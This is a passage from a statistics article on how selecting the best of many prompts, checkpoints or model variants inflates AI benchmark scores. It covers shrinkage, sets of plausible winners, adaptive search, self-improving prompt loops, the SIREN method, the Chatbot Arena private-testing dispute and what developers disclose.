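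When the scores come from shared items, the formula should subtract only each score's own noise from the observed variance, because noise that raises or lowers all the scores together doesn't spread them out. Suppose the 20 templates in the running example have an average score of 70.5%, a standard deviation of 1.3 points and a best score of 73.0%. The variance between templates is 1.69, of which their own noise accounts for 0.84. Half of the variance is therefore real, so w is 0.5 and the corrected score is about 71.8%. A developer who used the full SE² of 4.2 would conclude that there were no real differences and would shrink the best score to the average, 70.5%.

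In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, empirical Bayes removed only 22% of the inflation, probably because many of the leaderboard's 173 entries are weak. With true scores this spread out, the method attributes nearly all of the leader's advantage to ability, even though the few entries near the top are almost tied. Xu and colleagues note that the result is for the particular version they tried, which also ignores correlations between entries.

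Shrinkage did much better on pools of similar candidates. When Berman and colleagues simulated tests of web pages in which most versions had no effect, shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error for both the winner's true value and the highest true value. A set of prompt templates for one model is closer to this case than to a public leaderboard. But with only a few candidates, the estimate of τ² is very noisy.

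### Sets of plausible winners

A corrected score doesn't show whether the winner is really the best configuration. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined this using data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2. When the study resampled the test prompts, the reported winner was the best model only 0 to 58% of the time.

Selecting the wrong template does not always do much harm. In the earlier example with one template at 70% and 19 at 69%, one of the 69% templates usually wins, but deploying it instead of the best one loses only 1 point.

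The study's remedy is multiple comparisons with the best, an established method that returns a set of configurations containing the truly best one with at least 95% probability. In its usual form, a configuration stays in the set unless another scores higher by more than c standard errors of their difference. Here c is the 95th percentile of the largest lead, in standard errors, that any other configuration would have by chance over an equally good one. On the six tasks in *The Leaderboard Lottery*, the 95% sets contained 8 to 35 models.

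For the 20 templates in the running example, c is about 2.6, so the set contains every template within 3.4 points of the leader. The directional procedure selects very similarly, using the threshold √(log n), which keeps templates within 3.2 points of the leader.

A set of plausible winners, however, only has to include the best configuration on 95% of benchmarks, so c can stay the same regardless of the number of items. The directional procedure's set has to include every tied configuration, because each one adds to the inflation that the procedure simulates. If all 20 templates tie, the set of plausible winners contains all 20 on only about half of benchmarks. The directional threshold therefore has to keep growing with n. A threshold of √(log n) overtakes c at about 1,000 items.

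Using the set of plausible winners in the directional procedure would not solve the near-tie problem either, because the procedure would still treat every configuration in the set as exactly tied.

Ranking the whole leaderboard requires many more comparisons than finding the best entry. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) computes rank intervals for 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard by testing every ordered pair, item by item, for a total of 155,630 one-sided tests. It adjusts for the number of tests with either Holm's correction or Romano and Wolf's bootstrap, which also accounts for correlations between the tests. A model's possible ranks then depend on how many others are significantly better or worse. With this many tests, the simplest adjustment requires a gap of about 5 standard errors before the first pair counts as different. Finding a set of plausible winners requires adjusting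 only for comparisons between the best model and its 394 rivals, so a gap of about 3.7 standard errors is enough.

RULER's tiers have neither guarantee, because its rank intervals describe the resamples and don't provide joint coverage. The 13 entries in SWE-bench Verified's leading tier are therefore not a 95% set of plausible winners. With 173 entries and the disagreement that Wang's rule predicts, such a set would include roughly every entry within 6 points of the leaders, down to a score of about 73%.

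## What changes when the search itself uses the test items?

Every interval so far assumes that the developer fixed the set of configurations before seeing any results on the test items. The developer may look at all the scores and keep the highest, but may not use any score to design another configuration. Each configuration's average score is then an unbiased estimate of its true score, and luck inflates the result only through the final choice.

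Automated search often breaks this assumption. A prompt optimiser has a model rewrite the best-scoring prompt so far, often after showing it some items that the prompt got wrong. Competitors on a public leaderboard do much the same by hand when they submit, look at the score and adjust. Choosing the best of 34 saved checkpoints doesn't break the assumption, because the training run would have produced the same checkpoints whatever they scored on the test. The assumption does break if the developer uses those scores to decide which checkpoint to train further or when to change the learning rate.

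An adaptive search through a fixed list is less of a problem. If a developer writes 1,000 prompts in advance and an optimiser picks 50 of them to test, an interval that allows for all 1,000 is still valid.

### Candidates that could have arisen

When later candidates depend on earlier scores, the score matrix has too few columns because it omits candidates the search could have produced if the scores had been different. Suppose a deterministic optimiser writes 20 prompts in turn, and each new prompt depends on whether each earlier one beat the best score before it. There is one possible first prompt, two possible second prompts, four possible third prompts and so on, for a total of more than a million. The optimiser runs only 20 of them, but which 20 depends partly on which items happened to be in the test set, so a safe interval has to allow for all the possible prompts.

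Hoeffding's inequality gives a rough idea of the cost. The chance that a fixed configuration's score is more than ε too high is at most exp(−2ε²n), so with N possible configurations a safe margin is

ε = √( log(N/0.025) / (2n) ).

On 500 items, the margin is 8.2 points for 20 fixed prompts and 13.2 points for the million prompts in the tree. If the optimiser uses the exact score at each step, each step has 501 possible results instead of two, and the margin grows to 35 points.

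These are worst cases, but a simple attack shows that adaptive search can inflate a score far more than choosing from a fixed set of submissions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) considers a competitor who knows nothing about a set of yes-or-no questions. The competitor submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored at least 50%, and then submits their majority answer to each question. With 400 random submissions and 4,000 questions, a normal approximation puts the final score at about 57%, although the same method would score 50% on new questions. The best of the 400 random submissions would score only about 52.3%. An interval that allowed for all 401 recorded columns would start about 3 points below the final score and would almost never contain the true score of 50%.

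With k submissions, the error from this attack grows like √(k/n), whereas the error from choosing among a fixed set of k configurations grows only like √(log k / n).

### Limiting what the search can learn

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, restricts what the leaderboard reveals. It releases a new score only if that score beats the competitor's previous best by a margin η, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a competitor can see at most about 1/η improvements, however many submissions they make. This keeps the tree of possible submissions small enough for Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of every submission in it at once.

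With a suitable margin, the released score stays within a constant times

( log(kn) / n )^(1/3)

of the highest true score submitted so far, with high probability and for any strategy. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times √(log k / n), even for a fixed menu. The Ladder's guarantee is too weak to be of direct use on most AI benchmarks. For 20 submissions and 95% confidence, the most favourable margin gives an error bound of about 39 points on 500 items and 8 points on 50,000.

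The guarantee also assumes that each competitor has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a competitor with M accounts raises the number of items needed for a given accuracy roughly in proportion to M.

At about the same time, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues studied the more general problem of answering many questions about a dataset when each question may depend on earlier answers. Their reusable holdout compares a model's score on the training data with its score on a held-out set. If the two differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the held-out score with some noise added. Otherwise it returns the training score. The held-out set can then be used for a very large number of questions, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. One of their related algorithms, as Blum and Hardt describe it, has an error of about √(r log k / n), where r is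 the number of rounds in which the analyst uses earlier answers to choose new questions. Testing 20 prompts in four batches of five therefore gives a much smaller error than testing them one after another.

Real competitors have usually overfit the test items much less than the attack does. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle photo-rating competition whose public leaderboard used 3,600 items. They found little overfitting, and the leading submissions did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones. They suggest that a competitor who only checks whether a new submission scores well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder's rule. The similarity between image classifiers that Mania and colleagues measured probably also limits overfitting.

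This evidence comes from test sets with thousands of items. Prompt optimisers often reuse far fewer, and there the overfitting can be severe.

### Loops that keep whatever scores better

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies systems that rewrite their own prompts. In each generation, a model proposes K rewrites of the current prompt, and the system scores them on a small set of items and adopts the best one if it scores higher than the current prompt. The system's log therefore shows an improvement with every accepted change.

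Their formula gives the average amount by which the best rewrite's measured gain exceeds its true gain. It assumes normal distributions and a fresh set of items. Let s be the standard deviation of the rewrites' true scores and e the standard deviation of the noise that each rewrite doesn't share with the others. Then

overstatement = E[M_K] · e² / √(s² + e²),

where E[M_K] is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, as before. When all the rewrites are equally good, s is zero and this is the earlier formula for ties. With four rewrites and s and e both equal to 5.6 points, which is a realistic level of noise for 16 items, the overstatement is 4.1 points. On 256 items, e falls to 1.4 points and the overstatement to 0.35.

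Accepting only measured gains adds to the problem when most rewrites are harmful. Suppose a rewrite lowers the true score by 5 points and the measured difference has a standard error of 5 points. The system accepts it 16% of the time. When it does, the average measured gain is 2.6 points, so the log overstates the change by 7.6 points on average. Harmful rewrites were common in the experiments. After the first generation, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current prompt, depending on the model and task.

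The formula doesn't cover repeated use of the same items, so Hu and Tang measured that case directly. They fixed the design and hypotheses in writing before the runs began. Small Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions (TREC), classifying bank customers' requests (Banking77) and solving school math problems (GSM8K), with eight runs per setting. Hu and Tang measured true progress on a separate set of 600 items.

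With 16 selection items, the final prompt's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on the separate set. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77 with 16 items, the loop's score rose by 12.5 points while its accuracy on the separate set fell by 0.6 points.

Validation scores also overstated the gains from two widely used prompt optimisers. GEPA rewrites prompts after reflecting on failures and chooses among them using the same validation set throughout. With 16 validation items and 1,000 scoring calls, its validation score rose by 38.8 points on TREC when the real gain was 19.2, and by 18.8 points on Banking77 when the real gain was 1.2. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this doesn't show that they are inflated. For MIPROv2, which writes its instructions first and then searches among them, validation scores overstated the gains by 5 to 7 points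 with 16 items.

Comparing the measured overstatement with the formula's prediction supports the idea that the recorded columns understate the search. Hu and Tang used the number of recorded candidates as K. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicted. They note that GEPA's candidates themselves come from selection on the validation set. For MIPROv2 on TREC, whose candidates come from a nearly fixed menu, the formula predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points, and the actual overstatement was 5.5. The comparison is only suggestive because the two optimisers also differ in other ways.

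Stricter acceptance rules didn't help the loops find better prompts. Under one rule, the loop chose a rewrite using half of the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 items, the final prompts scored 1.6 points lower on average than when the loop accepted every measured gain, though the difference could be chance. Requiring a statistically significant improvement lowered scores by 7 to 12 points on TREC, because many real improvements failed the test.

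Correcting the reported gain is easier than correcting the search. Hu and Tang scored the starting prompt and the current prompt on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's nominal budget when it used 16 items, and removed the average bias from the reported gain. The typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still as large as many real gains. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

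### SIREN

SIREN, the method that Yang Xu, Jiefu Zhang and colleagues propose in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* for reporting results after an adaptive search, also uses items that played no part in the search:

1. Run the search on its own items and freeze a shortlist of the candidates it found.
2. Take a separate pool of items and split it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Score every candidate on the scoring half and turn the scores into weights. Candidate k gets a weight proportional to exp(S_k/τ), where S_k is its score and τ is a setting called the temperature. (This is the softmax function, and τ has nothing to do with a model's sampling temperature.)
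4. Use these weights to average the candidates' scores on the held-out half.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with ten random splits and average the results.

Applying a multiplier bootstrap to each item's estimated influence on the final result then gives the interval. The calculation includes both ways an item can influence the result, through the held-out scores and through the weights.

The items in the separate pool can't have influenced the shortlist, so the fixed-menu assumption holds again. The statistical guarantee therefore applies to a given shortlist, no matter how adaptive the search that produced it was. It doesn't cover what another run of the search would find. Xu, Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work.

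The tests of SIREN used the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with 11 open-weight models and four search budgets. One search method sampled prompts at random and kept ten. The other used DSPy, a framework for optimising prompts, and kept six. The table shows each method's average difference, in points, from the reference value. The reference value is the average result of SIREN's rule over 10,000 random splits.

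| Subject and search | Highest score in the pool | Best on one half, scored on the other | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.07 | +2.16 | +0.04 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

(The paper's main table has 1.37 for the first entry. The 3.07 is the average of the corrected figures in a later table, and it agrees with the paper's overall average of 1.85 points for this method.)

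### An average in place of the best

Most of the difference in the first row of the table comes from SIREN's choice of reference value, not from luck. The table is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that picking the highest score inflates it by 1 to 3 points and that SIREN removes the inflation.

The experiments used a temperature of 1 and scores between 0 and 1. If two candidates have accuracies of 0.75 and 0.70, the better one's weight is e^0.05 = 1.05 times the other's, so the weights are 51.2% and 48.8%. The weighted average is 72.6%, compared with a plain average of 72.5%. If one candidate in a shortlist of ten is at 75% and the others are at 70%, the best one gets a weight of 10.5% and the weighted average is 70.5%. SIREN's estimate is then close to the accuracy a developer would get on average by picking from the shortlist almost at random.

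The table's middle column separates the two effects. It comes from ordinary sample splitting, repeated ten times, so luck in the selection can't inflate it. On the mathematics questions with random search, it is still 2.16 points above the reference, because the best candidate really is better than the average one. The highest score in the pool exceeds the middle column by 0.7 to 0.9 points in every row. Only this gap can come from luck, and some of it reflects the poorer choices a developer makes with half the items.

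For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at the smallest budget, the reference was 21.3% and the highest score was 32.4%, an apparent bias of 11 points. Repeated sample splitting gave 32.3%, so almost none of the 11 points was luck. For Phi-3.5 in the same setting, the default prompt scored 19.2%, and the best candidates averaged 23.5% on items that had not been used to choose them. SIREN's estimate for the tuned system was 17.4%, below the default, so a developer who relied on it would have rejected a prompt about 4 points better than the default.

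Xu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the table mixes estimation error with a difference between reporting rules. In an appendix, they compare each method with its own target and find average errors of 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. But this check treats the observed scores in the pool as the true ones, so the highest observed score equals the highest true score by construction. The 0.22 points therefore reflect only regret, not the full winner's curse.

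They also tested whether SIREN's target matches what they set out to estimate, which is the average performance of the prompt that a repeated search would return and deploy. They reran a search for Qwen3-8B on law questions ten times. The returned prompts averaged 35.2%, and the mean of the weighted averages was 34.4%. The 95% interval for the difference between the first run's weighted average and the returned prompts' average was −3.0 to 1.9 points, which is too wide to show that the two targets are within a point of each other.

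### Why smoothing makes the statistics easier

The weights change smoothly as one score overtakes another, so the weighted average has an ordinary linear derivative everywhere. The delta method and the bootstrap therefore work even at ties and near-ties, and the weighted average's error is approximately normal in large samples.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues checked this in simulations with two candidates and 500 items, at a temperature of 0.1. When they chose the better candidate on each split, the 95% interval covered its own target only 89.8% of the time at some near-ties. The bootstrap missed the variation caused by the winner changing between splits and underestimated the standard deviation by up to 15%. With softmax weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

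If all the candidates are equally good, any weighted average of their true scores equals the best true score, so smoothing does not lower the value being estimated. In simulations with 50 tied candidates and 500 items, the highest score was 4.3 points too high and the naive interval had 49% coverage. Intervals centred on SIREN's estimate had 94 to 95% coverage.

When the candidates differ, a lower temperature brings the weighted average closer to the best score. If the weights are computed from the true scores of K candidates, the weighted average of those scores is at most τ · log(K) below the highest one. Guaranteeing a gap of at most half a point with ten candidates requires a τ of about 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. But the difference between two templates in the running example has a standard error of 1.3 points, six times as much. At that temperature, ordinary noise can move nearly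 all the weight from one candidate to another, and the smooth approximation breaks down on a benchmark of 500 items. Smoothing therefore replaces the highest true score, to which the impossibility result still applies, with a different quantity that is easier to estimate.

A developer can keep the useful part of SIREN without using its weights. They can freeze the shortlist, set aside a pool of unused items, pick the candidate that scores best on the pool, and compute the threshold-free interval. This interval covers both the highest true score on the shortlist and the winner's own true score. Each pool works only once, because if the developer sees the result, resumes the search and returns to the same items, those items have become part of the search.

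## What can be said when the losing runs are unpublished?

A model report usually gives one score per benchmark. The developer may have tried one configuration or two hundred, and most methods for correcting the score require some information about the losing configurations.

| Method | What it needs to know about the losing configurations |
|---|---|
| Directional procedure, hybrid interval, RULER | Each one's score on every item |
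| Formula for the average inflation at a tie | How many there were and how often two of them disagree |
| Ceiling on the average inflation, exact interval | An upper limit on how many there were |
| Retest on fresh items | Nothing |

A headline score supplies none of this information, and a public leaderboard doesn't supply enough of it. Xu and colleagues' adjustments allow for selection among the published entries, but each entry may itself be the best of several private attempts.

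### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about unpublished runs concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now called Arena that ranks AI models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired contests. An AI model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests.

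In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that some companies were privately testing many variants of a model on the site and publishing only the best score. They had sampled 5,864 contests between January and March and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second.

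To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200. Testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary box in the paper still gives about 100 points for ten variants. They also ran two live tests. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

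The site's operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. The note puts the selection bias from testing M variants with n votes each at a constant times

√( log(M) / n ).

In LMArena's own simulation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each raised the best score by only about 11 points. LMArena added that new votes after release drive this bias to zero. It also argued that helping a company find its best variant is one purpose of a benchmark, and objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of their simulated scores arbitrarily.

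Both sides have a stake in the answer. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena sells evaluations to AI labs, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

### Luck and real differences

The two sides nearly agree on how much luck inflates the best score. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues give the standard error of a score after n votes as about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The variants' errors are almost independent because the variants answer different prompts. For 50 identical variants, Singh and colleagues calculate an inflation of 17.7 points, but they use the upper bound √(2 log K) in place of the expected maximum. The expected maximum of 50 standard normal draws is 2.25, which gives an inflation of 14 points,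 close to LMArena's 11.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives a median of 3,464 votes at launch. With that many votes, the best score among 27 identical variants would be inflated by about 12 points. The same study gives boosts of 32 to 56 points for the best of 27, but those figures come from a sample of only 4,676 contests.

The simulated gain of 50 points is mostly real improvement. The scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points for the best of 20 to be 50 points above average. With 3,000 votes each, noise has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so the true scores must have a standard deviation of about 26, because variances add. The winner's observed score is then only about 3 points above its true score, by the formula Hu and Tang used for self-improving prompts. The other 47 points are a real advantage over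 the average variant.

LMArena is therefore right that choosing a better variant is not bias. Most of what Singh and colleagues call "selection bias" is a real difference between variants, which is why, as they point out, it doesn't vanish however many votes the site collects. LMArena is also right that the 50 points depend on an assumed spread in the variants' quality. If the variants had been equally good, the best of 20 would have gained about 12 points by luck alone.

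The live tests fit this account. If the published margins are ordinary 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the difference between the two identical copies' scores has a standard error of about 15 points. Their 17-point gap is then unremarkable, as LMArena said. But it also shows how many leaderboard places a company could gain by luck if it published the higher score and withdrew the lower one. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is 2.2 standard errors, so one was probably better than the other.

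LMArena's claim about new votes is correct in the long run but optimistic about the speed. If the score combines old and new votes, the inflation shrinks only in proportion to the old votes' share. Suppose a company picks the best of 27 identical variants after 3,000 votes each, which inflates the score by 12.7 points. After 2,000 new votes the inflation is still 7.6 points, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 35,000 new votes. Dropping the votes that decided the choice would remove the inflation at once. Arena can restrict a score by date, and did so in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its leaderboards from votes cast since the start of that month, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, which gives no reason.

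The strongest argument against private testing concerns fairness between companies. Suppose two companies have equally good pools of variants, and one submits a variant chosen at random while the other submits the best of 20. With the spread used in the simulation, the second company's model will on average be 47 points better, as judged by Arena's voters. Its score is nearly right, but the ranking partly reflects how much private testing each company could do. LMArena replied that any provider may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs.

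Choosing a better variant also helps users only if the company releases it. In April 2025, Arena said that the Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison 2025). Arena then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry. Even a perfect correction of the customized version's score would not have given the public version's true score.

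### Arena's current rules

Arena's policy as of late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows companies to privately test several variants of an unreleased model under code names. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes for each variant, unless the company withdraws it first, and shares the results privately. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish the number of variants or the losing scores, although Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be permanent and public. With 1,000 votes each, the best score among 27 identical variants would be about 22 points too high.

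The main change is that, since September 2025, Arena has marked scores from anonymous testing as "preliminary" until the released model has collected "enough fresh votes". The policy sets no minimum number. In its original reply, LMArena had planned to require 2,000, but only if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena now also requires written confirmation that any model made available early on the site is identical to the one the company will release.

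### How many attempts would explain a lead?

An outsider who doesn't know how many configurations a developer tried can reverse the calculation to find how many equally good ones would produce the reported lead by luck. Suppose a developer reports a score 1 point above a rival's on 500 items. In the running example, where the templates are tied and any two disagree on 42 items, picking the best of five inflates the score by 1.07 points on average. So even if all five are no better than the rival, the developer will report a lead of about 1 point on average.

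The answer depends heavily on how often the configurations disagree. The table compares the running example with a case that has 105 disagreements, which is typical of two different models by Wang's rule.

| Lead over the rival | Tied attempts needed, 42 disagreements | Tied attempts needed, 105 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 2 | 2 |
| 1 point | 5 | 3 |
| 2 points | about 42 | 8 |
| 3 points | about 1,100 | about 32 |

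A 3-point lead from small changes of wording would be hard to explain by selection alone. For agents that take a different path on every run, about 32 attempts would be enough for selection alone to produce a lead that large, and an automated search can easily make that many.

These counts describe averages, so they don't show that a lead is real. A developer who made only one attempt can also be lucky, and so can the rival. Yang and Chen turned the idea into a statistical test in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026). They ask how many hidden attempts it would take for a lead to stop being statistically significant.

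Their calculation assumes that every hidden variant is exactly as good as the rival. This is the worst case, because a weaker variant is less likely to produce a large lead, and a better one would make the developer's claim true. Measure all scores in standard errors, and let ρ_w be the correlation between two variants and ρ_b the correlation between a variant and the rival. The chance that the best of k variants leads by more than m is

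P(lead > m) = E[ 1 − Φ( (m − G)/√(1 − ρ_w) )^k ],

where G is a normal variable with mean zero and variance 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b. It represents the luck that all the variants' leads have in common, like the shared part s in the earlier coverage formula.

Suppose the variants are templates from the running example, with ρ_w = 0.8, and each disagrees with the rival on 105 of the 500 items, so that ρ_b = 0.5. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a single attempt would need a lead of 3.4 points to be significant, and the best of 20 hidden attempts would need 4.8 points. A 5-point lead would remain significant with up to about 30 hidden attempts, but with only up to nine if the variants were less alike, with ρ_w = 0.5.

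Nobody outside the company knows this correlation, so Yang and Chen report a curve that gives a number of attempts for each possible value of it. The curve doesn't estimate how many attempts the company made. It also applies only to a fixed set of candidates, not to a search that used earlier scores to design later ones.

Most published rankings lack statistical support even without hidden attempts. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that a model is better than the one ranked just below it. They found that 391 were not significant even if each developer had made only one attempt. Of the other three, the claim for the third-ranked model would no longer be significant if there were three hidden attempts.

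### Assuming a limit on the number of attempts

An outsider can also assume a generous limit on the number of configurations tried and calculate an upper bound on the average inflation from reporting the best score. For a true score of 70% on 500 items, the bound is 5.0 points for 20 configurations, 6.2 for 100 and 7.6 for 1,000, however the configurations' scores are correlated. The inflation on a particular benchmark can exceed this bound because the bound applies only to the average.

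The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is more useful here because it allows for the luck of a single benchmark. If the best of 20 configurations scores 73.0% on 500 items, the interval's lower end is 66.5%. If the developer might have tried as many as 1,000 configurations, the lower end falls only to about 64%, and the upper end stays the same.

A poor guess at the number of attempts therefore does limited harm. A sceptical reader can assume 1,000 attempts and still conclude that the best configuration's true score is probably above 64%. But the interval requires independent right-or-wrong items and a list of configurations fixed in advance, so it is of little use after an adaptive search.

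### Testing the winner again

A retest on fresh items avoids these assumptions. The outsider runs the released configuration on new items from the same population and computes an ordinary interval. The losing runs don't affect the validity of this interval, even if the search was adaptive.

The retest gives an unbiased score, but it rarely proves that the published one was inflated. If both scores come from 500 items, their difference has a standard error of 2.9 points. The published score would have to exceed the retest score by about 5.7 points for the drop to be significant, but the average inflation in the running example is only 1.7 points.

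Rerunning the model on the original items is a much weaker check. It can reveal that a developer kept a lucky run, but not that a configuration happened to suit those items. Epoch AI found that the scores developers reported on GPQA-Diamond matched independent runs. This is evidence that developers didn't pick lucky runs on that benchmark, but it is little evidence about whether they chose their prompts using scores on the same 198 questions.

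Outsiders who retest a model also need the right configuration, because prompts, tools and the company hosting the model can all change its score. Epoch AI describes one case in which the developer Minimax reported a 23-percentage-point difference on the customer-service benchmark tau-bench between its own interface and a standard one. A low retest score can therefore mean that the outsider used a different configuration.

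### What developers disclose

Developers often describe the configuration that produced a score but seldom the ones they rejected. For example, OpenAI's public evaluation code for its gpt-oss models includes the prompt template for GPQA-Diamond and a default temperature of 1.0. This is enough to repeat the test, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI compared other templates first. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. That changes the number of items but doesn't show how many attempts OpenAI made.

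Anthropic used final snapshots for most evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so it did not choose the best checkpoint for each of those benchmarks, but readers can't tell from this how many prompts and scaffolds it compared. Readers at least know from the "highest single-agent" label on Claude Sonnet 4.6's BrowseComp score that there were other single-agent scores.

Disclosure is rarer still among smaller developers. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) surveyed 300 of the most downloaded fine-tuned language models (existing models trained further for a particular task) on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In a random sample of 198 model cards, the documents that describe each model, 144 gave evaluation scores but only three reported results from more than one training run. One card disclosed that the released run was chosen from several random seeds, and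 three disclosed a choice among configurations. None of the 98 cards for the most popular models reported several runs.

Two cards in the survey described the released model as the best of three seeds but gave only the winner's score. This could mislead someone who repeats the training. Choi and colleagues trained one model 59 times, changing only the random seed. Most runs scored about 97%, but about one in five failed to reach an acceptable level. At that rate, a developer who publishes the best of three runs would publish a failure less than 1% of the time, but a user who trains the model once would get a failure about 20% of the time.

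*Evaluation Cards* (2026) looked at 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results. Outside evaluators supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat each test, and developers supplied 0.0%. Comparing sources is also rarely possible, because 98.2% of the nearly 50,000 combinations in the full collection had results from only one party.

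### The least that would be enough

A developer could make an interval computable by adding three facts to a score:

1. The number of items and the number of correct answers.
2. The number of configurations scored on those items, including abandoned ones and repeated runs, if the developer could have reported any of them as the result.
3. Whether any score on those items influenced the design of a later configuration.

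If all the configurations were fixed in advance, the reader can calculate the exact interval from the number of correct answers, the number of items and the number of configurations. For example, "365 of 500 correct, best of 20 configurations, all fixed in advance" gives an interval of 66.5% to 76.8%. If some configurations were chosen after seeing earlier scores, the number of configurations isn't enough, and the developer should report a score on items that the search never used. When items come in clusters or the score is an average over several runs, the reader also needs a standard error that accounts for the clustering or averaging.

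A fourth fact, how often the configurations disagree, would let readers estimate the inflation. The average over all pairs is enough for a rough estimate, but a safe calculation needs the largest disagreement between any two configurations. A pool of near-copies can have a low average and still include one very different configuration, which adds another chance of a high score by luck.

For a score that combines several benchmarks, the developer has to give the disagreement for each one separately. Yang and Chen illustrate this with five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model, scored on the average of two benchmarks. MMLU has about 14,000 items and GSM8K about 1,300, so GSM8K produces 91% of the noise in the average. The versions' answers have a correlation of 0.90 when all the items are pooled, but their average scores have a correlation of only 0.46. A reader who used the pooled figure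 would put the inflation at less than half its real size. (If the tested subjects in MMLU are themselves a sample of possible subjects, the correlation between the average scores rises to 0.92, so the developer also has to specify what the items represent.)

Publishing the whole score matrix would let readers use every method in the table. For 20 configurations and 500 items, the matrix is 10,000 ones and zeros. The developer could leave out the text of the items and replace the configurations' names with numbers, which would protect the benchmark and any commercial secrets.

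Arena once had a rule close to this. LMArena's 2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard and allowed the release of votes on unlisted models under the label "anonymous". The current policy promises only "a fraction of the data".
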